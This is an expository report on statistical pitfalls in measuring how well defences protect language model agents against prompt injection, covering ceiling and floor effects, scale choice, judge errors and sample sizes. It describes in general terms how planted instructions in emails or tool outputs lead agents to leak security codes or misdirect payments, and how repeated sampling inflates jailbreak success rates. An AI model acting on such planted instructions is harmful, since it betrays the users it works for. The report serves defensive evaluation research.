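# Ceiling Effects and the Choice of Attacks in Testing the Robustness of Language Model Agents

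## Robustness tests of language model agents and their upper and lower limits

A robustness test of a language model agent measures how often an attacker can make the agent do something its user never asked for. Developers and researchers mostly run such tests to find out whether a safety measure works, by attacking the agent with and without the measure and comparing the results. The outcome depends heavily on which attacks they pick. If the unprotected agent already resists nearly all of them, the measure has almost nothing left to prevent, and even a good one looks useless. This is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when the attacks are strong enough to defeat the agent with or without the measure, which also hides the value of a good one. Both terms come from the testing of people. If every pupil gets full marks on an exam, for example, a ceiling effect makes it impossible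 to tell from the results which of two teachers taught better.

### Agents, planted instructions and defences

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a code interpreter. The definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps track of its situation over many turns and makes plans. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which the model works. The user makes a request, and the model reasons and issues a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, and the model continues in this way until it gives a final answer.

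The weak point is the results that tools return to the agent. An agent that books a hotel reads reviews, and an agent that sorts an inbox reads emails, and almost anyone may have written them. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for its user. In a direct injection, the adversarial text arrives in the user's own message. Both the user's request and the planted instruction reach the model as text, and Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The attack succeeds if the agent acts on the planted instruction, for instance by forwarding a security code to the attacker or by paying a genuine bill into the wrong account.

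An intervention, or defence, is any change meant to make the agent resist such attacks. Some defences retrain the model. Others leave the model unchanged and instead mark off untrusted text in the prompt, filter tool outputs before the agent reads them, or limit which actions the agent may take. The baseline agent is the same agent without the defence.

### How evaluators test a defence

The evaluator starts with a list of ordinary user tasks and a list of attacker goals. Each attack case pairs a task with a goal. The evaluator plants the attacker's instruction where the agent will come across it, lets the agent work on the user's task, and then checks whether the attacker's goal was reached. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack cases in which the goal was reached. The evaluator runs the whole set once on the baseline agent and once on the defended agent, and the difference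 between the two rates is the usual measure of the defence's effect.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, is the best-known test of this type. It simulates four environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank), each with its own tools and dummy data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions. Pairing each of the 97 user tasks with each attacker goal written for the same environment gives 629 attack cases. Ordinary program code decides whether an attack worked by inspecting the state of the environment, for example to see whether the agent sent an email or transferred money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

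In a 2024 study, baseline agents differed widely in how often an attack succeeded. One generic attack, a message telling the agent to do another job before the user's, succeeded in 47.69% of cases against GPT-4o and 0.95% against Command-R+. The most effective defence tested was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, the model picks the tools that the user's task requires, and the agent can then use only those. A planted request to send an email therefore fails if the agent was only supposed to read. The filter cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from about half to 7.5%. It cannot help when the tools for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of cases.

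AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 combinations of task and attack, according to Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Researchers still use it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs on 13 models from six providers.

Agent Security Bench, or ASB (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), covers more kinds of attack in simpler environments. It has ten scenarios, including e-commerce, investment and IT management, each with its own agent, and 400 attacker tools. An attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tool. The indirect injection setting has 400 fixed cases, each of which combines a scenario with one of the 40 attacker tools written for it (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026, *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*). ASB also tests direct injection,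 poisoned memory and backdoors, on 13 language models.

An ASR means little on its own, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Evaluators therefore also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. *CT0* (2026) reports results on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two fixed attacks. A guard that inspects the agent's proposed actions cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but completed benign tasks also fell from 23 to 13 out of 32.

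### Ceiling and floor

Robustness here means one minus the attack success rate (ASR), for a stated set of attacks and number of attempts. It measures how often attacks fail, whatever the reason, so an agent that lacks the skill to carry out the attacker's instruction also scores as robust. Robustness ranges from 0% to 100%, and comparisons can be misleading near either end.

A ceiling effect occurs when robustness is so close to 100%, and the attack success rate (ASR) so close to 0%, that further improvement hardly shows. A floor effect occurs at the opposite extreme, where robustness is so close to 0%, and the ASR so close to 100%, that even a real improvement hardly shows.

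The literature uses these words inconsistently, sometimes in the opposite sense. Many researchers think in terms of the ASR, for which zero is the bottom of the scale. Ma and colleagues, for example, describe defences that hold an attack "near the floor", meaning that almost no attack succeeds; in this report, that is the ceiling. Bounite and Iklassov use "floor" for the share of verdicts that change when they repeat a run with identical settings. *ACEA* (2026), which sets attacking and defending models against each other in an arena, uses "saturation" for scores of zero that reflect a resistant target. From here on, ceiling and floor always refer to robustness.

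### One defence, three agents

To illustrate the distortion, suppose an evaluator has 100 attack cases and a defence that stops exactly half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whichever agent it protects.

The defence halves the number of successful attacks on Agent A, from 60 out of 100 to 30, and this improvement is easy to see. It also halves the number on Agent B, but only from 2 to 1. Agent C resists all 100 attacks without the defence, so the defence cannot reduce the number any further.

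| Agent | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Robustness without | Robustness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 2% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The example assumes that the defence is equally good in every row. But an evaluator who tested it on Agent B would report a gain of one percentage point, based on a single case that might well have gone the other way if the test were repeated. Testing it on Agent C would reveal nothing about the defence, because the result would be 0 and 0 whether the defence stopped every attack, stopped none, or never ran because of a bug.

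Comparing defences by how far they lower the ASR can also mislead. A much weaker defence, which stops only a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, would lower Agent A's ASR from 60% to 54%. Anyone who compares this six-point drop with the better defence's one-point drop on Agent B will pick the wrong defence.

The opposite limit appears when the attacker is too strong for the test. Suppose the attacker now gets twenty tries at each case against Agent A, and the case counts as lost if any try works. Each try has a 60% chance of success without the defence and 30% with it, and the tries are independent, which real ones seldom are. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.4²⁰ without the defence, about one in 90 million, and 0.7²⁰ with it, or 0.08%. The ASR is then 100% without the defence and 99.9% with it, so the score barely reflects that the defence halves the attacker's chance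 of success on each try.

### The limits in published results

Both limits occur in real tests. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. With Progent, the attack success rate fell from 19.0% to 1.9% in the banking environment and from 58.3% to 10.8% in Slack. In the workspace environment, it was 0% with or without Progent. Because a zero could also have meant that the test was broken, they checked the record of a representative case and found that the model had read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. They concluded that the workspace tasks "cannot discriminate between defenses".

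This small study by a security company was not peer reviewed and covered only the first eight user tasks of each environment. Progent showed no visible benefit in the workspace, but it reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed there under attack from 56.3% to 28.5%. If the researchers had tested only the workspace, they would have had good reason to reject a defence that worked well in the other two environments.

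The ceiling can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so every defence they added also scored near zero. A reader who sees only the defended figure will credit the defence with what the model did by itself. The ceiling also makes it hard to compare two defences that both lower the ASR. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares a simple sanitizer, which cleans the text that tools return, with CaMeL, an elaborate system that controls how data flows through the agent. Their ASRs were practically the same, and only utility separated them. The sanitizer may be as safe as CaMeL, or the attacks may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

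Near-zero baselines are a practical problem with current models, though much depends on the route of attack. *False Floors* (2026) cites a set of 140 handcrafted browser attacks, none of which succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. By contrast, attacks planted in agent skill files succeeded in 50.5% of the paper's own undefended runs, pooled over five models. The two sets of attacks also differ in design, so the gap can't be attributed to the route alone. Still, it shows that a score of zero depends on the particular set of attacks as well as the agent.

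ASB includes results near both limits for one kind of defence, which puts delimiters around the user's request and instructs the agent to obey nothing outside them. Zhang and colleagues found that delimiters reduced the ASR of indirect injection on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 59.00% to 23.75%. On LLaMA3.1-8B, the ASR of indirect injection rose from 5.50% to 9.00%. The ASR of direct injection on GPT-3.5 Turbo was 99.75% both with and without delimiters. A reader who saw only one of these results would conclude that delimiters work well, do slight harm or do nothing, depending on which one it was.

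The limits of the scale do not explain every disappointing result, however. The ASR for indirect injection on GPT-4o was 62.00% without delimiters and 66.75% with them. The defence had plenty of room to show an improvement, and the attacks were not so strong that nothing could stop them, so delimiters most likely did not protect GPT-4o against these attacks. The LLaMA result is much harder to interpret, because even halving the ASR would have lowered it by less than three points. Bounite and Iklassov found that two undefended runs of one agent on ASB can differ by up to five points solely because the software lists the tools in a different order.

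A finding of "no difference" can therefore be good evidence against a defence or no evidence at all. An evaluator needs to know when it means that the defence does nothing, and which attacks have a success rate that changes clearly when the agent's robustness changes by an amount that matters. This report calls such attacks discriminating. They are difficult to find, because an evaluator who searches for attacks that produce a difference may find a difference that isn't real.

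## How the scale of measurement changes comparisons near the limits

Suppose one defence lowers an agent's ASR from 50% to 30%, and a second defence, tested on a different agent, lowers that agent's ASR from 4% to 1%. The first drop is much larger in percentage points (20 against 3), but the first defence stopped only two fifths of the attacks that used to succeed, while the second stopped three quarters. Evaluators will therefore choose different defences depending on whether they compare percentage points or proportions. The choice of scale matters most when a result is near 0% or 100%, because a change that is small on one scale can be very large on another.

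Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They also study things they can't observe directly, such as how much information a person holds in memory, and often they can only count how many attempts at a task succeed.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, defence and agent interact if a defence helps one agent more than another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many such interactions support no conclusion about the hidden quantity.

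His example is an imaginary memory experiment. People try to recall an item after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, one of which gives better recall. Recall falls over time in both conditions, but further in the worse one. A researcher would probably draw three conclusions: people remember more in the better condition, they forget over time, and they forget faster in the worse condition. The first two follow as long as more information in memory always means better recall. The third doesn't follow, because it depends on exactly how information in memory translates into a probability of recall, which nobody knows.

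Loftus drew four possible curves relating information to the probability of recall, and applied each to the same recall data. All four are monotone, meaning that more information always gives a higher probability. If the curve is a straight line or the first of three that flatten towards the top, people forget faster in the worse condition. With the second flattening curve, they lose the same amount of information in both conditions, and with the third, they forget faster in the better condition.

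A change of scale can also create an interaction where there was none. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a car journey of 100 km, an example they credit to Loftus. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal changes in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14.

Crossover interactions are the exception. If a defence lowers one agent's ASR and raises another's, no order-preserving change of scale can make the two effects equal, because it preserves the direction of each effect. The same is true if the defence reverses which of two agents is more robust. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions nonremovable and the others removable.

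*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a simple rule for telling them apart. A two-by-two table contains three effects (one for each factor, plus the interaction), and the smallest is always uninterpretable. In the opening example, the two agents differ by 37.5 points on average, and the defences lower the ASR by 11.5 points on average. The interaction is half the difference between 20 and 3, or 8.5 points. It is the smallest effect, so these figures can't show which defence did more to weaken the agent's underlying tendency to obey planted instructions.

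Knowing the curve that links this tendency to the ASR would help. Loftus found that a rough idea of its shape is sometimes enough. If the curve only flattens as it rises, most interactions become interpretable. But if the curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, he found that knowing the shape helps no more than knowing that the curve rises. Researchers commonly assume an S-shape for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as an attack succeeding, so an evaluator would need the exact formula.

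A larger table allows a stricter test, which Loftus takes from measurement theory and which goes by the name of double cancellation. It needs at least three rows and three columns. Here are the numbers from one of his examples, relabelled as the ASRs of three agents:

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Weak defence | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Strong defence | 10% | 35% | 55% |

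The agents have the same order in every row and the defences have the same order in every column, so the table has no crossovers. If there is a hidden scale on which each defence lowers every agent's score by the same amount, the weak defence must lower scores by more than the gap between Y and Z, because Agent Y with no defence (70%) scores higher than Agent Z with the weak defence (65%). The step from weak to strong must lower scores by more than the gap between X and Y, because Agent X with the weak defence (45%) scores higher than Agent Y with the strong one (35%). Together, these steps mean that the strong defence must lower scores by more than the gap between X and Z, so Agent X with no defence should score higher than Agent Z with the strong defence. It scores lower, at 50% against 55%, so no such scale exists, and at least one of the defences works better on some agents than on others,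 whatever the scale. If Agent Z scored 40% with the strong defence, a change of scale could remove the interaction. With real data, the evaluator would also have to rule out chance as the explanation for a five-point gap.

Wagenmakers and colleagues examined how widely psychologists understood Loftus's argument 33 years after its publication. They searched 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks and found no mention of it. They showed invented results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four noted in their written answers that the removable interaction was removable. They also plotted all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classed four as nonremovable. They had to classify almost half of the 66 by eye because the articles did not report enough detail, and one journal may not represent the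 field. Even so, the results suggest that trained researchers readily misread such data, and a table that lists the drop in ASR for several agents is easy to misread in the same way.

### Lines that touch

Most of the interactions in the journal fell into a category that Wagenmakers and colleagues added to Loftus's scheme. In these interactions, a treatment has an effect in one group and none in the other, so the lines on the graph touch without crossing. In theory, no change of scale can remove such an interaction, because a difference of exactly zero stays zero. In practice, a researcher has to show that the effect is zero, and failing to detect an effect does not show this. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore call these interactions borderline. They warn against relying on a condition that was too hard or too easy, because small differences are very difficult to detect there. Garcia-Marques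 and colleagues give the same warning about lines that touch only because of a ceiling or a floor.

The Progent results of Narisetty and colleagues fit this description, with a large drop in ASR in Slack and none in the workspace, where no attack succeeded even without the defence. A plot of the two environments would show a steep line for Slack and a flat line for the workspace. The flat line lies at the ceiling, so it is very weak evidence that Progent doesn't work in the workspace, though a reader might conclude from the plot that it works only in Slack.

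The delimiters that Zhang and colleagues tested are a better case. They more than halved the ASR of indirect injection on GPT-3.5 Turbo but slightly raised it on GPT-4o, which at face value is a crossover. Even if the small rise was only noise, the ASR on GPT-4o stayed nearly flat and was far enough from both limits that an effect like the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been obvious. The conclusion that delimiters protected GPT-3.5 Turbo much better than GPT-4o therefore does not depend on the choice of scale.

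Garcia-Marques and colleagues point out that a curved scale can also hide a real interaction, so equal drops in ASR do not show that a defence works equally well on two agents. Rohrer and Arslan note in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that a ceiling can hide even a crossover, because everything beyond it gets the same score. For example, a defence could make a very resistant agent slightly less resistant, and the harm would go unnoticed if the attacks in the test were too weak to succeed either way.

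### Points, ratios and odds

Evaluators can describe a fall in ASR on at least three scales. Percentage points give the difference between the rates with and without the defence. A ratio divides the rate with the defence by the rate without it, from which evaluators can work out the share of successful attacks that the defence prevented. The odds are the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails, so an ASR of 50% means odds of 1 and an ASR of 90% means odds of 9.

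Suppose a defence cuts the odds of a successful attack to a quarter of their original value on every agent. The table shows the effect on three agents with different starting odds.

| ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Drop in percentage points | Share of successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 21 | 23% |
| 50% | 20% | 30 | 60% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 75% |

The defence is equally effective for all three agents when measured by odds. In percentage points, it looks most effective on the middle agent and almost useless on the last. By the share of otherwise successful attacks it prevents, it looks most effective on the last agent and least effective on the first.

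The same three scales give these results for the two defences in the opening example:

| Change in ASR | Drop in percentage points | Share of successful attacks prevented | Odds with defence, as a share of odds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 20 | 40% | 43% |
| 4% to 1% | 3 | 75% | 24% |

Percentage points favour the first defence, and both of the other scales favour the second.

The scales measure different things. A drop in percentage points shows what share of attempted attacks the defence prevents from succeeding. The first defence prevents one successful attack in every five attempts, and the second prevents one in every 33. This is the number that matters to someone who is about to deploy these two agents and expects attacks like those in the test, because it measures the harm avoided. Calculating it requires no theory of how the defence works, but the result holds only for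 that agent and that mix of attacks. For example, no defence could produce a drop of 20 points on an agent with an ASR of 4%.

The share prevented is the fraction of otherwise successful attacks that the defence stops. It carries over to another agent only if the defence stops the same fraction whichever agent it protects. That is plausible for a filter that recognises some attacks and misses others regardless of the model behind it, though even then the attacks that succeed against a strong agent may be the ones the filter misses. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Cutting the attack success rate from 4% to 1% removes three quarters of the successful attacks but raises robustness only from 96% to 99%, an increase of about 3%. The first defence raises robustness from 50% to 70%, an increase of 40%, so it again ranks higher by this measure.

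The odds ratio avoids this problem, because swapping successes and failures only inverts it. It measures how far the defence shifted the agent's hidden tendency to give in, assuming that this tendency translates into attack success along a logistic (S-shaped) curve. Nobody observes the tendency directly, and assuming a different curve would give a different result.

Rohrer and Arslan simulated a case with almost the same numbers, in which a company of 10,000 employees tests whether mentoring stops people from quitting. Mentoring lowered the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The drop in percentage points was larger on site (13.9 against 3.4), but the proportional drop (76% against 30%) and the shift in log odds were larger among remote staff. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants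 to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor the on-site staff. If it expects the high quitting rate on site to end with the pandemic that caused it, the shift in the hidden tendency to quit is the better guide, and that favours mentoring the remote staff.

Developers of agents face both kinds of decision. To protect today's product, they should look at percentage points. To choose a defence for next year's model, whose baseline ASR may be much lower, they need a measure that is likely to carry over. Ratios or odds are better candidates for this, but developers should check on several agents whether they do carry over. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting the results on every reasonably defensible scale, which takes an evaluator little effort if the paper gives the raw counts.

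### False interactions in regression models

An evaluator with results from many agents may fit a regression, a formula that uses the agent and the defence to predict whether an attack succeeds, and include a term for their interaction. The scale is easy to overlook because the software sets it. An ordinary linear regression works in percentage points. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, studied the effects of using linear regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

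One simulation study generated data from a logistic model in which two factors each had an effect but did not interact. It repeated this 10,000 times for each setting, with samples of 250 to 1,000. When the outcome occurred about half the time, linear regression reported an interaction no more often than expected by chance. When the outcome occurred about 88% of the time, false findings were common, and larger samples produced more of them because they increased the regression's power to detect the spurious interaction. Logistic regression on the same data kept false findings at the expected 5%.

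A linear regression can find an interaction between two factors even when the model that generated the data contains none. Let *b*₀ be the log odds of the outcome when both factors, *x* and *z*, are at their average, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the effects of *x* and *z*. In a polynomial approximation of the logistic curve, the product *xz* has the coefficient −*b*₀*b*₁*b*₂/8. This coefficient is zero when the outcome occurs half the time, because *b*₀ is then zero. Otherwise, a linear regression includes it in its estimate of the interaction. The estimate becomes less trustworthy as an agent's ASR moves away from 50%, although the bias shrinks again when successes or failures become extremely rare.

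Logistic regression did well here because Domingue and colleagues generated the data from a logistic curve, and it could go wrong if real attacks on agents follow another curve. The linear result is still correct as a count of attacks prevented. A defence that prevents 30 attacks in 100 on one agent and 1.5 in 100 on another prevents more on the first, but that does not show that it changes the first agent's behaviour more.

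### Results of exactly zero

None of these scales can recover information from a test in which no attack succeeded. Loftus excluded such results by assuming that no probability in the experiment is exactly 0 or 1. An agent with an ASR of 0% both with and without a defence will show no change on any scale, because equal numbers stay equal when they are rescaled. The ratio of the two rates is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The odds are zero in both conditions, so the log-odds used in logistic regression are minus infinity.

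A common way to handle zero counts is to add a small amount to every count. Suppose a defence reduces successful attacks on an agent from 3 out of 100 to none. If the evaluator adds half a case to the successes and half to the failures in each condition, the odds of a successful attack fall to about a seventh of their original value. With a tenth of a case instead, they fall to about one thirty-second. The size of the estimated effect therefore depends largely on the correction, since the data are the same. When both conditions have zero successes out of the same number of cases, the corrected odds are identical, and the defence appears to have no effect only because of the correction.

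A score of zero is compatible with many true success rates. If attacks succeed independently 2% of the time, a test of 100 cases will show no successes about 13% of the time. At a true rate of 0.5%, it will show none about 61% of the time. The defence that cuts the odds to a quarter could therefore be working as well as it does on other agents without changing the scores. Detecting its effect would require more cases or stronger attacks.

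Rohrer and Arslan offer a remedy for ceilings on rating scales, where many people give the highest possible answer. They use a regression that treats each top score as meaning "this high or higher", and in their simulation it removed a false interaction that the ceiling had created. The regression uses the people below the ceiling to estimate how the outcome changes with the other variables, then extrapolates beyond it. This cannot work for an agent that resists every attack in both conditions, because it has no results below the ceiling.

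### When attack success rates are comparable

In the examples so far, the ASRs have all correctly measured the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published ASRs often do not. They write mainly about jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model comply with a harmful request, but they intend the argument to apply more widely.

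Chouldechova and colleagues start with a clinical trial in which 40% of patients on standard care are alive after three years, compared with 65% of those on a new treatment. The claim that the new treatment is better concerns all patients of this type, so the trial's figures serve as estimates of survival rates in that larger population. An attack success rate (ASR) likewise estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a distribution of attacker goals, and conditions such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. They set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. A trial that compared three-year survival on standard care with two-year survival on the new treatment would fail this condition however many patients it had. Measurement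 validity means that each ASR accurately measures the probability it stands for.

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison of two jailbreak methods by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. With their own method, they generated 392 responses to each harmful prompt, using 49 different settings for how the model picks its words, and scored only the most promising response. With the older method, they generated one response per prompt. Even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time.

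Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 prompts, drawing 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. When they counted only one response per prompt, the ASR stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. When they counted a prompt as broken if any of the 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts, but it raised the chance on others from practically zero to a small value, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 responses. The advantage that the earlier study found came mostly from the number of responses, not from the settings themselves.

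Loftus's argument concerns changes of scale that preserve order, but changing the number of attempts can alter the order itself. Two agents could both have an ASR of 20% on a single attempt if a fifth of the attacks always succeed against the first and the rest never do, while every attack has a 20% chance of succeeding against the second on each attempt. After 49 attempts, the first agent still has an ASR of 20%, while the second is close to 100%.

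A measured ASR can be invalid because of the prompts or because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a well-known study and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They also give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge recognises a share *T* of the real successes and wrongly reports success in a share *F* of the failures, an agent with a true ASR of *α* will have an average measured ASR of *Tα* + *F*(1 − *α*). Two systems with the same true ASR of 50% can score 60% and 46% under a judge that is right 80% of the time on both, if its mix of errors differs between them.

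The formula implies that a judge's false alarms can badly distort ratios for agents near the ceiling. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly reports 3% of failures as successes. In the opening example, the first defence lowers the true ASR from 50% to 30%, which this judge would record as a drop from 46.5% to 29.1%. The second lowers it from 4% to 1%, recorded as a drop from 6.5% to 3.9%. The share of successful attacks prevented hardly changes for the first defence, from 40% to 37%, but falls from 75% to 40% for the second, because most of the successes recorded against the defended agent are the judge's mistakes. Measured in percentage points, both drops shrink to 0.87 of their true size. An evaluator who prefers ratios or odds for a highly robust agent therefore needs a judge with very few false alarms, which is another reason to check outcomes with program code, as AgentDojo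 does.

A ceiling effect fits only partly into this scheme. Suppose an evaluator runs the same weak attacks on an agent with and without a defence, gives the attacker one attempt each time, judges every case correctly and gets 0% twice. The two probabilities are comparable and the measurements may well be accurate, so both conditions hold. The problem is the distribution of attacks that defines the probability. If the evaluator wants to know how the defence copes with capable attackers, the success rate of weak attacks is a poor definition of what to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a mismatch between a concept and its definition a conceptual gap. If the evaluator wants to know about weak attacks, there is no gap, and the result is correct but uninformative. A trial that tested a heart drug on healthy twenty-year-olds would have the same problem, because nearly everyone would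 survive with or without the drug.

The two conditions also do not determine which scale to use. Even if both are met, and 50%, 30%, 4% and 1% are all sound measurements of comparable probabilities, two evaluators could still disagree about which defence is better. They would have to agree on whether they want to prevent the most attacks on these particular agents or find the defence that is more likely to work on the next agent.

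## How many cases it takes to detect an improvement

Even if two evaluators agree on a scale, they still have to show that the improvement they measured is more than luck. For the defence that lowers an agent's ASR from 50% to 30%, a standard calculation gives a requirement of about 90 attack cases with the defence and 90 without it. The defence that lowers the ASR from 4% to 1% requires about 420 of each, even though it stops a larger share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Closer to the ceiling, the required number soon exceeds the size of the common benchmarks.

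### Comparing two separate groups of cases

The calculation starts from two risks that the evaluator is willing to take. A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the defence does nothing. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Let *p*₁ be the true ASR without the defence and *p*₂ the true ASR with it. The number of cases *n* in each arm (the undefended or the defended half of the test) is then approximately

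*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors by which the two measured rates must differ to be significant in a two-sided test, which covers both a rise and a fall in ASR. The 0.84 is how many more standard errors the true difference must span for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The term in square brackets measures how much the outcomes vary from case to case.

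If a defence halves the ASR from 50% to 25%, the bracketed term is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Dividing it by 0.25² gives 7, and multiplying that by 2.8² (about 7.85) gives 55 cases per arm. The table shows the same calculation for lower baselines.

| ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Cases per arm | Successful attacks expected without defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 | 28 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 43 |
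| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 46 |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | 15,700 | 47 |

When attacks rarely succeed, an evaluator needs to see about 47 successes against the undefended agent to detect a halving of the ASR (last column), and the rarer successes are, the more cases it takes to collect them. With AgentDojo's original 629 cases in each arm, an evaluator can detect a halving with 80% power only if the baseline ASR is at least about 7%. With ASB's 400 cases of indirect injection, the baseline has to be at least about 11%.

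Improvements are just as hard to detect at the floor, where almost every attack succeeds. In the earlier example of Agent A, an attacker with twenty tries per case had an ASR of practically 100% without the defence and 99.92% with it. Telling these two rates apart takes nearly 10,000 cases per arm. If the attacker gets only one try, the same defence lowers the ASR from 60% to 30%, and 40 cases per arm are enough.

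### Running the same cases twice

The formula assumes that the two arms contain unrelated cases. Evaluators of agents usually run the same cases with and without the defence, which allows a more sensitive comparison called McNemar's test. This test uses only the cases whose outcome differs between the arms. Let *b* be the number of attacks that succeed only without the defence, and *c* the number that succeed only with it. If the defence does nothing, each of these cases is equally likely to fall in either group. The *p*-value is the probability that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as *b* and *c* did, and a result counts as significant if this is below 0.05.

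This means that near the ceiling, there may be too few successful attacks to detect even a perfect defence. Suppose five attacks succeed against the baseline agent and a perfect defence stops all five. Then *b* is 5 and *c* is 0, and the *p*-value is the probability that five fair coins all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is not significant. With six baseline successes, the *p*-value is 0.031. An evaluator therefore needs at least six baseline successes to get a significant result, and adding cases in which the attack fails both times does not help.

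Stopping six attacks is enough for significance only if no new attack succeeds against the defended agent. If one does, the defence must stop eight others, and if two do, it must stop ten. A one-sided test, which tests only for a fall in ASR, reaches significance with five stopped attacks and no new successes. But it can't detect an increase, and delimiters did raise the ASR of some agents on ASB.

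In tests by Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases. At that rate, 900 cases yield about three successful attacks, and it takes about 2,000 cases to get six. An evaluator who uses this attack on this model will almost certainly find no significant benefit from any defence.

Pairing can still greatly reduce the number of cases needed. If a defence stops each successful attack with a probability of one half and never causes a new success, it has about an 85% chance of stopping at least six of 15 baseline successes, which is enough for a significant result in McNemar's test. At a baseline ASR of 2%, 750 cases will yield 15 successes on average, compared with the 2,300 cases per arm in the table. The saving shrinks or disappears if outcomes vary from run to run, because some cases will then change in each direction by chance.

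### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successes still sets an upper limit on the ASR. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. It is almost exactly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent that resists all of 200 attacks could therefore have a true ASR of up to about 1.5%. For the 140 handcrafted browser attacks that all failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the limit is about 2.1%.

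The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and it assumes that the test ran properly. Bounite and Iklassov describe four runs of ASB in which the server rejected all 400 requests because of their format. No request reached a model, but ASB still reported an ASR of 0% for each run. They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases that fail for technical reasons.

### What recent studies could detect

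An evaluator with a fixed number of cases can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the test would usually find. A few recent studies of agents report it. The three described here don't test indirect prompt injection, but the same statistical problem applies to them.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested software that checks the results tools return to an agent. When a result looks wrong, the software adds a warning and a list of other tools to try. They planted faults in the results and counted how many tasks the agent completed. In a simulated shop with 50 tasks, one type of fault gave an order an impossible status. The warnings raised the number of completed tasks from 6 to 20. Fourteen tasks went from failure to success and none went the other way, so McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.00012. A second type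 of fault made the sums in an order inconsistent. The agent completed 35 of the 50 tasks with or without warnings, because nine tasks went from failure to success and nine from success to failure.

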